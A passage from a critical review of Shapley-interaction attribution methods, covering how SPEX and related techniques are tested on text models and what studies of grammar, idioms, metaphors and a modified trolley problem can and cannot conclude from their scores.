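Oh tested the labels on functions whose logic determines the right answer. For example, one input of an AND is gated if the other condition isn't met. On fitted models, the taxonomy gave the right label in 86% to 88% of cases. It was right for nearly all amplified, reversed and standalone features, but for only 76% of gated and 74% of redundant ones. Rules that used only Shapley-based scores for the feature and the pair were right about half the time and never distinguished gated features from redundant ones. Oh then applied the taxonomy's own rules to n-Shapley scores, adding the total attribution of all the other features, and accuracy rose to between 84% and 91%. With another Shapley-based score, computed exactly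 for tree models, it rose only to between 77% and 81%. The improvement therefore comes from accounting for what the other features do by themselves, which an analyst can do with existing indices.

In another test, the labels for fitted models matched the labels for the true function 95% of the time when Oh counted effects as relevant only if they were at least a tenth of the output's standard deviation. With a threshold of a hundredth, agreement was only 60% to 70%. When one feature was nearly a copy of another, boosted trees mostly used one of them, and the taxonomy labelled the copy inactive in 72% of cases, which is correct for the model but not for the data. All the data were tabular, and Oh did not test whether the labels help people.

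### How well a surrogate predicts masked text

The most common test on real text models measures how well a surrogate built from the scores predicts the model's output on masked texts. Surrogate fit, or R², is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to the variance of the model's outputs. A surrogate that always predicts the average output has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². For the invented phrase "not very bad", the best sum of a constant and three word scores has an R² of 0.25 over the eight subsets of words, and adding pair scores raises it to 0.996. The Shapley values must sum to the output for the full phrase, so they fit the partial texts badly and have an R² of −0.35.

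Kang and colleagues measured the fit of SPEX on 10,000 random maskings of each text, replacing each removed word with an "unknown word" token. They used 160 film reviews with a DistilBERT classifier. For Llama 3.2 3B, they used 100 questions from DROP, which requires arithmetic on a paragraph, and 100 from HotpotQA, which draws on several Wikipedia articles. The features were words for the reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA.

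| Texts and number of features | SPEX | Banzhaf values (additive) | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
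| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

A dash marks texts on which the method was too slow to run. SPEX fitted better than the additive methods in all 17 groups of texts that Kang and colleagues tested, with R² higher by 0.04 to 0.49. Banzhaf values are close to the best additive fit on random maskings, so their R² estimates how much of the variation comes from features acting separately. For the longest reviews, this estimate is 59%. SPEX explains another 12% by including interactions, leaving 29% unexplained.

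Methods that list every candidate set did about as well as SPEX where they could run. On HotpotQA questions with 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf of order 3 had an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. SPEX has the advantage of also working on longer texts.

Estimation error, rather than the index itself, can also cause a poor fit. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, order-3 Shapley-Taylor scores had an average R² of −711. This probably reflects noisy estimates, since the order-2 scores reached 0.46 on the same texts.

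Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words and HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, with 1,000 test maskings per text. Across these and an image-captioning dataset, it fit roughly 15% to 25% better on average than an additive lasso. ProxySPEX kept improving with more model runs after the lasso had stopped. SPEX needs so many runs that it only became competitive with the lasso near the top of the tested range of runs.

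All these R² values are measured on heavily masked text. Each word is kept with probability one half, so about 95% of the random maskings of a 400-word review keep between 180 and 220 words. The original review is one of 2⁴⁰⁰ possible maskings and almost never appears in the test. A surrogate could therefore have an R² of 0.99 and still be very inaccurate on the original review, which is the text the analyst wants to explain.

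Random masking also gives long phrases little weight in R². Suppose one word raises the output by 1 whenever it is present, and a five-word idiom raises it by 1 only when complete. Both have the same effect on the output for the original text. But the idiom is complete in only one masking in 32, so it contributes about an eighth as much variance as the single word, and a surrogate that misses it loses very little R².

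A high R² is evidence that the surrogate has captured how the model treats text with half its words missing. To check whether the surrogate also fits the model near the original text, an analyst could report R² separately for maskings that keep at least 90% of the words. The analyst would usually need to draw a dedicated sample of these, because random masking almost never keeps that many words.

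### Removing the top-ranked words

The removal test stays closer to the original text. The analyst uses the surrogate to choose the r features whose joint removal should change the model's output most, removes them, and measures the change as a share of the original output.

The invented phrase shows why interactions help an analyst choose which two words to remove. The best additive surrogate gives "not" a score of 1.15 and the other two words −0.35 each, so it predicts a change of 0.8 whether the analyst removes "not" and "very" or "not" and "bad". The actual changes are 2.6 and 0.6. A surrogate with pair scores predicts both correctly, so an analyst using it would remove "not" and "very".

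In tests by Kang and colleagues, SPEX performed about as well as second-order methods on short reviews. On DROP and HotpotQA texts with 32 to 63 features, the features SPEX chose changed the output more than those chosen by any other method tested. On longer texts, they changed it more than those chosen by the additive methods. Butler and colleagues report that the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by additive methods. With the same number of runs, SPEX did better than the lasso only on film reviews.

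The comparison may have made the lasso look worse than it was. An additive surrogate like the lasso predicts the largest change when the removed words all push the output in the same direction. Butler and colleagues write that they chose the lasso's features by the size of their coefficients. If they ignored the signs, some of the removed effects cancelled.

A large change proves that the chosen words have a large joint effect, but words can have one without interacting. The test may also fail to distinguish between methods that disagree. Oh replaced the top-ranked features of a wine-quality model and found average changes in probability of 0.155 for SHAP, 0.148 for LIME and 0.146 for Oh's own method, compared with 0.097 for a random ranking. The three methods did almost equally well, although their rankings agreed only moderately.

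### Sentences that people marked as necessary

In HotpotQA, annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring interactions from each method, calculated the share of marked sentences in each interaction, and averaged the ten shares. SPEX had a higher average than order-3 Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of model runs. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's largest three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

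The average measures whether a method finds the marked sentences, not whether it finds their interactions. Suppose people marked sentences A and B, and a method's top three sets are A alone, B alone, and A with an unmarked sentence C. The shares of marked sentences in these sets are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the method scores 0.83 without pairing A with B. If the list may contain single sentences, as the formula allows, an additive method could also score well, but Kang and colleagues did not include one in this comparison.

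The annotations also mark what a person needs to read to answer the question. Llama may have learned from its training data where a director was born, in which case the marked sentence would have little effect on its answer, and a correct method would score badly on that question. The match in the 128-sentence text is still persuasive, because three particular sentences are very unlikely to rank highest by chance. It is evidence both that Llama used these sentences and that SPEX found them. A mismatch would not show whether Llama had ignored the sentences or SPEX had missed them. Archipelago's correlations with phrase ratings and the test on marked token pairs in Gemma 3 have the same ambiguity.

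### Grammar and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Other studies take the scores as given and use them to draw conclusions about language models. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) examines whether interactions follow the structure of language. An earlier version, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), measures interactions between pairs of tokens from English Wikipedia in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens.

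The interaction score for two tokens compares the model's output on the original text with its outputs when padding replaces the first token, the second, or both. This gives a mixed difference for the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The score is the norm of the vector of these differences, divided by the norm of the original output vector. Because the score is never negative, it can't distinguish tokens that reinforce each other from tokens that carry the same information.

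Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart or the predicted token was further away. Singhvi and colleagues therefore grouped pairs by both distances and, within each group, correlated the score with the number of grammatical links separating the two tokens. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, so grammatically close tokens interacted more. If grammar made no difference, about half of these correlations should have been positive, so this is good evidence of a relation. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for tokens far apart. The paper reports only the significant correlations, so the typical correlation is probably weaker than these.

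The evidence on idioms is less clear. In BERT, interactions between tokens of the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", were stronger than average at all distances. In GPT-2, they were stronger mainly when the tokens were further apart and further from the predicted token. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, an earlier abstract of the same study, described the idiom effect as weaker in models like BERT than in models like GPT-2. The comparison therefore seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

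Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the models treat idioms less as a sum of their words, but predictability could produce the same pattern. If one word of a familiar phrase makes the other easy to guess, removing either changes little and removing both changes a lot, so the score is large even if the phrase has no special meaning. Singhvi and colleagues themselves argue that context makes the pieces of a word predictable, which would explain why interactions in BERT were weaker between pieces of the same word even though the meanings of such pieces seldom add up. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model simply adds up the parts.

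Their main comparison controls for the distance between words but not for their frequency or predictability. A stricter comparison would use the same phrase in a literal sense, such as "break a leg" in a report about a skiing accident. The words and distances would then be identical, so a difference in scores would be much stronger evidence of an effect of idiomatic meaning.

### Metaphors in sentence pairs

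*Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models understand metaphors. The models had to decide whether a literal sentence implies or contradicts a metaphorical one, as in "The faculty meeting was highly aggressive" and "The faculty meeting was a war". The dataset has 1,500 such pairs. The prompt could also include the metaphor's source domain (conflict), its target domain (discussion) and an explanation of the correct label. GPT-4 generated the domains. Two annotators judged a sample of 200 and agreed only modestly on the quality of the domains, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.32.

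The test covered five models, each with and without ten worked examples. The best combination included at least one domain in seven of the ten settings, but adding only the source domain lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, in all ten. Adding both domains without the explanation lowered it in nine. Adding only the explanation helped the two smallest models and harmed the three larger ones, according to the table in Sengupta and colleagues' paper, although they write that the explanation improves performance in all settings.

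Sengupta and colleagues also calculated interactions with the F1 score as the value function and the three additions as features. For Mistral 7B without examples, the F1 score was 0.632 with no additions, 0.547 with the source domain, 0.681 with the target domain and 0.643 with both. The mixed difference is 0.643 − 0.547 − 0.681 + 0.632 = 0.047. They interpret a positive interaction as extra information the model gets from having both. But here the two domains together improved the score by only 0.011, and most of the interaction comes from the target domain undoing the harm from the source domain.

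Their strongest claim is that the model uses a form of metaphorical reasoning rather than simply imitating patterns. It rests on two examples that Mistral classified correctly, in which the metaphor and its source domain had high Shapley values. But "war" and "aggressive" often occur in similar texts, so a model that only matches related words would also give weight to "a war" and "conflict". The explanations could also help simply because they justify the correct label and may reveal it. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), which also tests models on whether one sentence implies another, argues that surface features matter more than deep understanding.

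Every pair in the dataset contains a metaphor, so there are no literal pairs for comparison. Another useful control would give the model the domains of a different metaphor. If "cooking" and "money" improved the score as much as "conflict" and "discussion", the benefit would have nothing to do with the metaphor.

### The altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a reasoning error. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The text adds that pulling the lever might cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model must say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

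The value function was the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues point out that this combination is typical of the original problem and suggest that the model may be overfitted to it.

The interaction doesn't show this, though it is plausible. Those four words also make the text a dilemma about a lever. With some of them masked, the text may no longer give a reason to pull anything, and the model may answer "true" even if the original problem was not in its training data. The 47 words of the text form about 178,000 sets of four, so an interpreter can often find a suggestive set among those with the largest scores. Kang and colleagues report no control that separates memory from an ordinary misreading.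 They could have replaced "trolley" with "cart" and the lever with a button, keeping the logic the same. If memory of the famous puzzle caused GPT-4o mini's errors, its accuracy should rise with the new wording.

Kang and colleagues ran a more informative check on Llama 3.2 3B, which was right only 11.8% of the time. For this model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, and to an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". A person would expect the opposite, because the risk of strain is one more reason not to pull the lever. When they deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The shortened problem is ordinary English, so this check avoids the doubts about masked text. The model was still wrong about four times out of five, so the sentence accounts for only a small part of the error.

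Annotators asked to mark which parts of the problem support the right answer would probably have included the sentence about stretching. A test against their annotations would have counted the negative scores from SPEX as mistakes, even though Llama was more accurate when the sentence was deleted.
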